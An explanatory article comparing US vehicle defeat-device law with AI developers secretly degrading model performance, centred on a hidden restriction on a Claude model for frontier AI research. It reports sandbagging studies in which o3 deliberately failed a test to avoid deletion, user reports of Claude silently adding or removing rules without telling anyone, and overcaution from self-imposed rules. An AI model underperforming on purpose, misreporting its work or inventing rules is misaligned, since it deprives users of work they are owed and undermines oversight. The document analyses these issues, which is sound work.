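# Hidden capability degradation in AI and the law of defeat devices

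## What are a defeat device and hidden capability degradation?

A defeat device is a part of a regulated product's design that makes a required control, such as a car's pollution controls, less effective in conditions expected in normal use. The law permits a short list of exceptions. The term comes from vehicle-emissions law, and most people who know it learned it from the 2015 Volkswagen diesel case. Hidden capability degradation, or hidden degradation for short, occurs when a developer deliberately reduces an AI system's performance without telling the affected user at the time. The AI company Anthropic shipped a restriction of this kind with its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and replaced it within days.

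With both a defeat device and hidden capability degradation, a maker sells a product whose performance drops under conditions that the maker chose and the buyer cannot easily see. This section starts with cars because regulators have had about fifty years to work out what to forbid in them.

### Certification and the fixed test

Before a car can go on sale in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that it meets the emission limits. Certification (in Europe, type approval) is official permission to sell a vehicle model, based on tests and the manufacturer's documents. According to EPA's *Overview of Certification and Compliance for Vehicles and Engines*, one certificate covers a whole engine family or test group, so the test car's results apply to many cars that nobody measures.

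Manufacturers do much of the testing themselves, at their own facilities. EPA audits their data and repeats some of the tests, according to *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. As of 2013, according to the government page *How Vehicles Are Tested*, EPA confirmed about 10 to 15 percent of fuel economy results, and manufacturers usually tested pre-production prototypes.

The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill, and a driver follows a test cycle, a schedule that sets the speed for every second. The American city schedule lasts 1,372 seconds, a little under 23 minutes. When EPA tests an engine on its own, it holds the room at 77 degrees Fahrenheit and controls the humidity. EPA's *Technical Capabilities of the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory (NVFEL)* explains that standard cycles make the results accurate and repeatable, because every car drives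 "the exact same way".

But because the schedule is the same for everyone, every engineer knows it in advance. Making exhaust cleaner usually means using more fuel, losing power or running less smoothly, and a manufacturer can get the certificate by accepting these drawbacks only during those 23 minutes. Campaigners call this cycle beating. In *Cycle Beating and the EU Test Cycle for Cars*, Transport & Environment described tests by a Swedish laboratory, Rototest, in which some models emitted high levels of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and ammonia when driven outside the official European cycle.

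Transport & Environment is a campaign group, but researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) found a related trend in fuel consumption. *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) reports that the gap between laboratory and road fuel consumption grew most in the European Union between 2001 and 2014. It grew comparatively little in the United States, which the ICCT attributed to penalties for manufacturers that misstate their figures. The EU had no central authority to order recalls or impose fines. Such a gap does not prove that any particular car has a defeat device, since ordinary tuning for the test also produces a gap. It does suggest that manufacturers respond to what the regulator measures and punishes.

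In-use testing, which means testing a product as sold and used, is of limited help if the test itself stays the same. EPA checks used cars, mostly between one and seven years old, but EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing* describes testing them on a dynamometer with the standard cycles again. This will catch a worn-out catalyst more readily than software that raises emissions only outside those cycles. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore lets EPA look for defeat devices under any driving conditions reasonably expected in normal use.

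### A plain example: the Cadillac chip

In 1991 Cadillac owners complained to General Motors (GM) about stalling, so GM designed a new chip for the engine computer. Whenever the climate control was on, for heating or cooling, the chip increased the ratio of fuel to air. The richer mixture was meant to stop the stalling, but it also overrode the emission controls and nearly tripled carbon monoxide emissions.

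EPA found this during routine testing in the autumn of 1993. With the climate control on, the engines emitted up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide a mile, against a limit of 3.4. A test with the climate control off would have missed the excess. GM had not described the design to EPA, and it recalled 470,000 cars in a settlement worth about $45 million. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995), an EPA official complained that certification "depends on complete and accurate information supplied by automobile manufacturers". GM denied knowing when it added the chip that emissions would exceed the legal limit, according to WardsAuto's *Cadillac Recall to Cost GM $45 Million*.

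The legal terms describe the chip closely. *§ 86.1803-01 Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) as any element of design, including software, that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to change how the emission controls work. An AECD is allowed in itself, but it becomes a defeat device when it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet, such as running the heater. There are exceptions, for instance when the vehicle needs protection against damage or accident.

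The chip did not recognise tests, and the American rule does not require a defeat device to do so. This matters for AI because a developer can weaken its model on a given topic without giving any thought to tests. People who know the subject from Volkswagen tend to assume that test recognition is central to the offence, and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) includes it in its definition for AI. As summarised in the paper, the definition requires a discriminator that detects evaluation, a concealed swap in behaviour, and a gap between tested and deployed performance. The formal version is looser. It requires only some property of the input that occurs at different rates in tests and in use, and "climate control off" might well qualify.

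### Evaluations and system cards

AI developers test their products too, though not on a fixed public schedule like the one for cars. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for tests both before and after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that evaluation before release, or *pre-deployment* evaluation, is still the dominant approach, and argues for continued auditing once people are using the system.

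Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Willison (2026) notes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long. Readers of a system card need to check which configuration the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products built on the same model, one with extra safeguards and one with some of them lifted, and labels which one each test used. On cybersecurity tasks, the safeguarded product performs about as well as an older, weaker model because the safeguards send the requests to that model.

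Some developers have been less careful about labels. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its submission policy as it expected, and revised the policy. Ferrara compares the episode with the Volkswagen case and finds his three elements, the discriminator, the swap and the gap, in both.

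### How a developer can weaken some answers and not others

Most people use an AI model through an app or a programming interface, and the model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can therefore intervene after a user sends a question and before the answer arrives. It mostly loses this ability with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and run the model on their own computer.

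Selective weakening starts with a classifier, a program that sorts requests, for example into those about biology and all others. Once the classifier has flagged a request, the developer can change the model's response in several ways.

A developer can alter a model's output without changing its weights. It can add instructions that the user never sees to the prompt, the input that the model processes. It can also apply a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its output towards or away from some quality.

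Fine-tuning is a deeper change, in which the developer trains the model on additional data after its main training. In "parameter-efficient" fine-tuning, the developer trains only a small set of extra numbers, and can attach this add-on for some requests and leave it off for the rest.

Two other methods don't require changing the model. A developer can allow less computation per answer, which often makes answers to hard problems worse. It can also send the request to a weaker model, which is a visible fallback if the developer tells the user.

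All of these techniques have innocent uses. A company may add prompt text to set a polite tone, or send easy questions to a cheaper model that handles them just as well. Like an AECD, these techniques detect a condition and change the output in response, and an observer cannot judge from the mechanism alone whether to object.

### Sandbagging, developer degradation and faults

A model that could have given a user a good answer may give a poor one because it held back on its own, because the developer held it back, or because something broke. The user sees the same poor answer in each case.

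Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability, and AI researchers mostly use the word for models that do this in evaluations. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted answers that would fail.

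How far the model acts "by itself" in such experiments is debatable. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that the paper that introduced the term for AI instructed its model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might reveal dangerous information. A model that obeys that instruction is much closer to developer degradation than to a model with plans of its own. In a later study, the researchers did not tell the model to fail, but they did tell it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Its scores fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Anthropic found milder evidence in a less contrived setting, biology evaluations of a version of its model with the harmlessness safeguards removed. The model showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use tasks. Anthropic did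 not think this changed its conclusions much.

Developer degradation is a decision by a company. Computer scientists studied it in other products, as "software doping", before anyone worried about it in chatbots. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) defines software as doped if the manufacturer has included a hidden function that intentionally favours some party against the interest of society or of the person who licensed the software. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) gives the example of a printer that rejects another company's ink cartridge even though the cartridge would work.

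The remaining cases are faults. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer *or user* intended. Read literally, this includes deliberate degradation, since no user intends to get a worse answer. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) draws a clearer distinction, noting that manufacturers intend some malfunctions, though not most, and that the intended ones are not bugs.

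Even so, intention comes in degrees. GM meant to enrich the fuel but denied knowing that this would push emissions past the limit. An AI company that reduces the computation behind each answer means to save money, but may not have checked how much worse the answers became. The software-doping researchers include intention in their characterisation but set it aside in their analysis. Ferrara leaves it out of his definition so that an outsider can apply the test by varying inputs and measuring outputs. But this test can't distinguish a scheming model from a scheming company. That requires the developer's records or an admission.

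### Three kinds of disclosure

A developer that weakens its product on purpose can still be open about it, and a lot depends on whom it tells and when.

General disclosure means stating publicly that a practice exists without saying when the developer applies it. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, as quoted by Willison, announced a restriction on some AI-development work and added that it would "not be visible to the user". Readers of the card learned that the restriction existed, but they still could not tell whether it had affected a particular disappointing answer.

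Notice at the time of use fills that gap because the developer tells the affected user that this particular answer was restricted. Under the revised arrangement, Anthropic tells people in its apps which model handled their request. By default, it blocks restricted requests from programmers' own software and gives a reason.

Disclosure to the regulator means that the maker describes and justifies a design to an authority, often in confidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a manufacturer applying for certification had to describe every AECD in detail and justify each one that made the emission controls less effective. EPA could reject the justification and refuse the certificate. The buyer might never learn about the design, even though EPA had seen it.

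These disclosures do not obviously substitute for one another. A regulator's approval does not help a researcher decide whether to trust the answer an AI gives today, and a dashboard notice would not have reduced the Cadillac's emissions.

The definitions also differ on what makes the conduct wrong. For Ferrara, concealment is essential, so a safety filter that openly refuses a request falls outside his definition. The American definition for cars does not mention concealment and is based on what happens to the emission controls in normal use. The software-doping researchers require both a hidden function and harm to somebody's interests. Each condition looks too weak alone, because products adapt to circumstances all the time, companies keep most of their engineering private, and an open refusal can harm a user as much as a bad answer, though the user then at least knows to look elsewhere.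 It is therefore unclear which of context-dependence, concealment and harm makes a product decision deceptive.

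## What have AI developers done to reduce performance without telling users?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a restriction that deliberately made answers worse when requests concerned certain subjects. Users could not see the restriction, which lasted about two days. This is the best-documented case because Anthropic described the design at launch and explained itself when it changed the policy. Most other accusations against AI companies rest on users' impressions, and the companies either deny them or attribute the problem to a mistake.

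### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic kept an earlier model of the same class from the public because it was so good at hacking. Fable 5 was the first model of that class that anyone could use, and Anthropic added new classifiers to make this safe. According to Anthropic's launch post, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and Anthropic wrote, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." It put the share of sessions with these visible fallbacks at under 5 percent.

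Anthropic left a fourth area out of the launch post but described it in section 1.5 of the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay from the day after the launch, reproduces the original wording. The area was "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first, largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of specialised chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would "limit effectiveness through methods such as" altered prompts, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. This wording allowed for other methods, and the section gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

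Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Outsiders could not check this estimate because affected users had no way to tell that they were affected. The estimate also excludes unaffected users who got a mediocre answer and wondered whether the restriction was the cause.

Anthropic added that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". Few people would call an answer helpful if the developer had deliberately made it worse, though a charitable reading is that the model would not refuse.

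Anthropic also wrote in the launch post that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. This claim covered secretly weakened sessions, since they involved no fallback. The claim was wrong for those sessions unless Anthropic had weakened Mythos 5 in the same way.

The promise to inform users applied only to the three listed areas, but a customer who read the announcement and skipped the 319-page card would have concluded that Anthropic always tells people when it gives them a weaker answer.

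### Why Anthropic restricted these requests, and why it hid the restriction

Anthropic justified the restriction on safety grounds. It worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" without matching safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it wrote that a technical barrier would avoid helping the companies most willing to break those terms.

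A breach of the terms of service doesn't show that someone is a dangerous rival. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, the consumer terms count training any machine-learning model as a competing use. Read literally, this covers a great deal of ordinary research.

Anthropic did not explain why it had made the restriction invisible until it abandoned the design. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation, which Anthropic posted from its developer account. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard, according to the company, could be aimed more narrowly and so shipped quickly "with very few false positives" (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake).

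The post does not explain why an invisible classifier can be narrower. Presumably, people who see that a classifier has blocked them will reword the request until it passes, so a visible classifier needs a wide margin, which also catches innocent people. If users can't tell when the classifier has fired, a narrower margin may be enough.

This engineering argument is coherent, but the hidden safeguard largely solved a scheduling problem. Anthropic chose to launch on time and conceal the safeguard, when it could have held the model back until a visible one was ready, as it had done since April over the hacking risk, or released the model without this restriction.

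The restriction was also hard to confine to its target, at least at first. Anthropic disclosed in the revised system card's discussion of model welfare that early prototypes of the restriction caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the unrestricted model. The disclosure includes little about the quality of the launched version's answers, but it suggests that weakening a model on one subject can disrupt its reasoning in ways the developer did not intend.

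In the same card, Anthropic assessed the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. It thought this unlikely, and expected that those developers would probably notice serious attempts through the model's visible reasoning or through "clumsy or inexplicable actions". For two days, Anthropic itself reduced the model's usefulness on closely related work, in a way designed so that users would not notice. The assessment originally had a footnote about the alignment of models under the restriction, which Anthropic removed from the revised card as no longer relevant.

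### The backlash and the reversal

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, for Fortune, that the reaction began within hours of the release. It came from both open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and AI-safety experts who usually side with it.

Many of the critics suspected a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would therefore advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

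Howard's objection is strong if the aim was to slow AI development as a whole. It is weaker if the aim was the one Anthropic emphasised, to avoid speeding up developers with poorer safeguards, though that aim depends on Anthropic judging its competitors well. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that both explanations can be true, since a company can be both sincerely worried about AI and anti-competitive.

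Other critics cared more about the concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to apply visible filters, though he found them frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and wrote that he could not trust it in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had no classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests, and Anthropic announced one about a day later.

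People also worried about how far the restriction reached. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested sarcastically that Fable would now go "a bit dumb" on the AI side of Alzheimer's research. That goes well beyond the target Anthropic had described, but nobody outside the company could see which requests the classifier would catch, and work on making models safe often involves training them. According to the essay, almost none of the many friends in safety research its author had spoken to could tell whether their own work would trigger the restriction, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all.

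The silent classifier also kept users from reporting its mistakes. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often flagged harmless requests, and users who saw the refusals reported them, which helped the company improve. Without such reports, the claim of "very few false positives" is much weaker, because the people best placed to find them could not see them. The essay adds that Anthropic could have widened the restriction over time, and users would at most have noticed a general decline without knowing its cause.

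Some prominent users did not join in the criticism. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, wrote about how far Fable 5 outperformed other public models and did not dwell on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic announced the change late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The new version kept the target and the safety argument but replaced the traffic estimate with an assurance that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development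 or research".

The spokesperson also said users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The visible filters in other areas can also catch harmless requests. A writer for Understanding AI was downgraded after asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" In Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks in a command-line environment, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, against 88 percent for Mythos 5.

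Anthropic had cited the need for speed to explain the invisible safeguard. In the revised card, it gave the same reason for the broad reach of the visible classifiers, which favoured robustness and coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly". With the launch date fixed, it could weaken answers secretly for a few people or openly for more. Doing so openly is easier to defend because a user who sees the notice can rephrase the question or complain.

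Under the new arrangement, Fable had already downgraded one commenter on the essay to Opus 4.8 while he was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, a task that does not seem to involve building a frontier model. He wrote that the quality of the work was high and that he would not have known about the downgrade without the notice.

The reversal did not satisfy Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited the company for changing quickly but thought the change did not fully restore trust.

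Willison also believed that this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. That does not rule out earlier ones that Anthropic did not announce.

### Quality complaints and changed defaults

An AI developer can make a product worse for everyone without using a classifier. Earlier in 2026, many programmers complained that Anthropic had quietly rolled out changes that degraded Claude Code, its coding tool.

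On April 23 Anthropic published an explanation. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, from the news site aiscroll, reports that the company found three separate changes that together looked like a broad decline. One came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it answers) from "high" to "medium" to make answers faster. Users preferred better answers to faster ones, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. The site blames much of the poor coding on an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, the steps at which it runs other programs.

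Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting, but its stated purpose was speed, which users also value, and the change did not target particular users. A programmer who knew about the change could presumably have reversed it. Many did not know, and spent weeks wondering whether their code, their prompts or the model was at fault. Anthropic had already restored the setting by the time it published its explanation.

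People have suspected OpenAI of a similar cut to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort in July 2026, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI openly gave paying users more access that month. It temporarily removed a five-hour usage window and reset their quotas, as eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* (2026) reports, and it pointed to the model's improved efficiency. "Efficiency" could mean that the model reached equally good answers with less computation or that it used less reasoning on each one, and users would see a faster or shorter answer in both cases.

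On August 6, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that sets how much thought ChatGPT puts into each response (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users got a button for harder questions. These controls let users who suspect the model is thinking too little ask for more, but they don't settle what happened in July or guarantee that a given slider position always gets the same amount of computation. Fable 5 also had adjustable reasoning effort, but its users could not switch off the hidden restriction.

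### The dating app and the claims of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, with another limit on AI research. This time it disclosed the limit in the launch post, which Breunig quotes. Anthropic said it had taken steps during training to hold back the skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Fable 5.2 would perform at about the level of the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 in areas such as kernel optimisation (tuning the low-level code that runs on AI chips) and improving language model architecture.

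This limit doesn't depend on a classifier recognising a request, because the model never acquired the full skill. Users don't get a notice with each answer, but they can find out what the model is bad at before they start work. Some will not read the disclosure.

On November 24, Pietro Schirano, a developer who has said he once did contract work for Anthropic, claimed on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. Others made similar claims over the following days. Jake Kozloski, the developer of a dating service called Keeper, wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating people's IQ. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the records that Kozloski posted. If they are accurate, Claude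 agreed to add the race policy, later removed it, and did not report the removal.

Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, denied that the company was responsible for this. He told Schirano that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time", and mentioned the limits that Anthropic had built into Fable 5.2 in training. In a longer post on November 27, he wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He added that, as far as the company could tell, some of the reports looked like what it calls overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". He said that users could ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic was working to reduce the problem in future models.

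These denials cover both obvious routes, training and intervention at the time of the request, but they are only posts by an employee. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German report, notes that Arbus wrote as "we" but that Anthropic had issued no official statement, and Pearl got no reply to a request for comment. Arbus also attributed only "some reports" to overcaution, which leaves others unexplained.

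The accusers' evidence is no better. KIberblick describes a test by a developer called Astropulse, who compared a model trained under Claude's supervision for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He then had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools. A single comparison can show that one assistant did a worse job than another, but not why, and Gemini's account of Claude's motives is an inference from the code. Schirano reported that Claude would admit to "a mistake" when challenged, but models readily apologise when a user accuses them, and Breunig argues that such apologies are not evidence of anything.

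Anthropic had announced that Fable 5.2 would be weaker at parts of machine-learning work than its general ability suggests, which could also explain complaints about that work. When a strong model is oddly poor at one kind of task, it can easily look as if it is underperforming by design.

Kozloski's complaint is harder to dismiss, because it concerns a particular change that Claude apparently made and failed to report. If so, the model withheld work by itself, which is not hidden degradation in the sense used here, since nothing shows that Anthropic chose it. Many people will have little sympathy for a racial filter, and other users of the dating service may have been better off without one. Even people who dislike the filter might prefer a model that openly refuses to build it, because a customer who cannot tell which instructions the software follows may miss a harmless error as easily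 as a well-meant one.

The events of June made all of this harder to sort out. Anthropic had once announced that it would secretly weaken some answers, and it now had to persuade people that it was not doing so. Arbus complained that screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card were circulating as if they described the current model.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Deliberate? | Triggered by context? | What the company told users | Who was worse off |
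|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, original restriction (June 2026) | Yes | Yes, by requests about frontier LLM development | General disclosure in the system card, no notice at the time of use | Affected developers, and researchers who could not tell whether it affected them |
| Claude Fable 5, revised restriction | Yes | Yes, by the same subject | General disclosure and notice at the time of use | The same developers, plus people whom the classifier flags by mistake |
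| Claude Code's default effort (March–April 2026) | The lower effort, yes; the perceived decline, apparently not | No | A public explanation after the company restored the default | Programmers with hard problems who kept the default |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort (July 2026) | Unproven | Unknown | Improved efficiency, then a control for users in August | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2's trained limits (November 2026) | Yes | No switch, but limited to certain skills | General disclosure in the launch post | People working on AI chips' code and model architectures |
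| Keeper's dating app (November 2026) | Anthropic denies it | Apparently, by race and IQ features | Possible overcaution, after the complaints | Keeper, if its records are accurate |

The original Fable 5 restriction is the only entry in which the company admits to every element of hidden degradation and the trigger was the subject of the request. The lower default in Claude Code comes closest. The trigger matters because a general decline like that one affects the company's best customers and its own reputation, so many people notice and complain. A restriction on 0.03 percent of traffic can continue for much longer before anyone outside the company has enough evidence to object.

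The table's column on intention is also the least reliable. Anthropic is the source for both the most damaging entry, the original Fable 5 restriction, and the denial in the last row. People reasonably tend to believe a company's confession more readily than its denial, but outsiders cannot use the Keeper records or the other public complaints to check the denial.

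## How did US regulators define a defeat device?

Outsiders who suspect a company of secretly weakening its product can rarely prove intent. US vehicle regulators mostly don't have to, because a manufacturer can break the defeat device rule without meaning to cheat, and has to explain a design when EPA has doubts about it.

### The elements of the definition

The Code of Federal Regulations defines a defeat device in section 86.1803-01 for cars and light trucks, and in almost the same words in section 86.004-2 for heavy-duty vehicles and engines. Both sections define it as an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) that weakens the emission controls in normal use, with four exceptions.

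An AECD must be an "element of design", which includes software, calibrations, hardware and "the results of systems interaction". Two components that weaken the controls only when they act together can therefore qualify. A catalytic converter that is too small for sustained high speeds does not, even though the car will pollute more on the highway, because nothing has sensed a condition and changed the controls. Regulators have to address that car's pollution through other emission rules.

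The closest the definition of an AECD comes to requiring intent is the word "purpose", and that purpose is only to change how the emission controls operate. An engineer who enriches the fuel to stop an engine stalling intends to change the mixture, and the regulations count "engine modifications and strategies" as part of the emission control system. It makes no difference whether the engineer also wanted to fool EPA or only wanted fewer complaints from customers.

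The definition sets no numerical threshold for the loss of effectiveness and does not require the car to exceed an emission limit. Under its investigation rules, EPA compares how the controls perform in normal driving with how they perform during the official tests, so a car can be cleaner than most others on the road and still have a defeat device.

The rule covers only "normal use," so it probably wouldn't apply to a design that weakens the controls only on a racetrack. Normal use depends on what one can reasonably expect, not on what the manufacturer had in mind. The definition for motorcycles, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025) reproduces, is narrower and covers only normal *urban* operation. That wording would have allowed a manufacturer to turn down the controls on the open highway, as makers of truck engines did in the 1990s.

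### The four exceptions

The first exception applies when the official test procedures substantially include the condition. Any extra pollution then appears in the measurements, so the manufacturer still has to meet the limit. The relevant tests are the certification driving cycles and fuel economy tests for cars, and the heavy-duty federal test procedure for heavy-duty engines. The word "substantially" leaves some room for argument about conditions that a test covers only briefly.

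Under the second exception, a manufacturer can justify an AECD as protecting the vehicle from damage or accident. For example, exhaust gas recirculation lowers nitrogen oxides (NOx), but an engine computer might reduce it when the engine is about to overheat. The manufacturer has to justify the *need* for the device, which is hard if another design would protect the engine with less pollution. The exceptions do not cover improvements to fuel economy, power or smooth running. European courts later had to decide how broadly to interpret a similar exception.

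The third exception covers engine starting. A cold engine needs a richer mixture to start, and an AECD may provide it, but may not "go beyond the requirements of engine starting". A manufacturer could not keep the mixture rich for the next ten minutes to make the warm-up more pleasant.

Emergency vehicles have their own exception, which allows an ambulance or fire engine to keep its speed and power when its emission controls develop a fault or run out of supplies, even if it pollutes more. The examples in the regulations are a clogged particulate trap and an empty tank of diesel exhaust fluid, the urea solution that many diesel engines use to break down NOx. EPA defines this category narrowly, so a pickup truck that is certain to receive a firefighting module would qualify, but one that only might receive it would not.

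Telling EPA about a design is not an exception, although hiding an AECD from the agency is a separate violation.

### An older wording based on sensing the test

In 1994 EPA adopted a different definition for non-road engines, such as those in construction machines. The definition, in section 89.107 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Defeat devices*), first listed any device, system or element of design that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions" and makes the emission controls less effective.

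The opening words of the non-road definition describe software like Volkswagen's better than the definition for cars does. Suppose a car's software infers from a motionless steering wheel that the car is on test rollers, and switches to a cleaner mode. On a city street, the car drives at the speeds and temperatures of the official test, but with its emission controls turned down. The manufacturer might claim the first exception by arguing that the test substantially includes city driving. That argument is poor, because the exception makes sense only if the test captures the extra pollution. The manufacturer could not make the argument at all under the non-road wording.

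The weakness of the non-road wording is the verb "senses". The Cadillac chip sensed that the climate control was on. Since the official test left the climate control off, one could say that the chip sensed operation outside test conditions or, equally, that it sensed a dashboard switch. If the law depended on that distinction, EPA might have to find out what the software was designed to recognise, whereas under the normal-use wording it can turn on the heater and measure the exhaust.

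EPA closed most of this gap in the next sentence of section 89.107, which also included any AECD that weakens the controls in normal use outside the test procedure, so the full non-road rule covered both kinds of device. The rule's opening words were not limited to normal use, so they could also cover a device that weakened the controls only in rare conditions, unless it operated only during starting or was "necessary" to protect the engine or equipment.

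Neither wording covers an engine that a manufacturer has tuned to do well in the test if no AECD weakens its emission controls outside the test. Much of the cycle beating that campaigners complain about may be tuning of this kind.

### Volkswagen's temperature switches and GM's chip

EPA issued its first circular on defeat devices in December 1972, according to a list of documents in *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules* (Ditlow, 2015), published for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Ditlow wrote that EPA warned Volkswagen that year and took action in 1973, when the company ignored the warning.

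The devices in that case were switches that turned off some of the pollution controls at low temperatures. The Daily Herald's *Carmakers cheating on emissions almost as old as pollution tests* recounts that EPA accused Volkswagen in July 1973 of fitting them to cars for the 1974 model year, and that the company then admitted it had already sold 1973 models with them. EPA suspected there were 25,000 such vehicles. Volkswagen settled for $120,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Gardella and Brunker, drawing on news reports from the time, put the payment in March 1974, though the settlement is often dated to 1973. The two also report that, according to the complaint, Volkswagen had not told regulators about the devices.

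The switches responded to cold air, and today's standard test is run at 68 degrees Fahrenheit or above. A device that works only below that temperature will be off during the test without having to detect it.

GM had a better excuse for its Cadillac chip because it was responding to real complaints about stalling. The company argued in WardsAuto that the cars met every applicable standard in the federal test and had valid certificates. It called fuel enrichment an accepted and widely used engineering practice, and noted that the average car on American roads emitted 23 grams of carbon monoxide a mile, more than twice what the Cadillacs emitted with the air conditioning running.

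None of this meets the definition's requirements for an exception. The valid certificate came from a test that left out the disputed condition. The comparison with an average car does not show how well the Cadillac's own controls were working, because the average includes old cars built to looser limits. The argument about necessity was more serious. According to GM, the government thought the chip should enrich the fuel only when the air-conditioning compressor was running, not whenever someone used the climate control.

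The repair weakened GM's position further. According to the Justice Department's *General Motors to Begin Cadillac Recall* (1996), the replacement chip cut carbon monoxide by more than half with the climate control on, and GM's own tests showed that it would not affect how the cars drove. If so, most of the extra pollution had been unnecessary. By then the recall potentially covered 587,000 cars, up from 470,000 in the original announcement. GM insisted that the recall was voluntary, but the Justice Department called it the first judicial recall aimed at environmental damage.

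### The truck engines that changed mode on the highway

In October 1998 seven manufacturers with 95 percent of the American market for heavy-duty diesel engines settled a much larger case. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reported that 1.3 million engines were affected. The engines met the limits in a 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the NOx limit on the highway.

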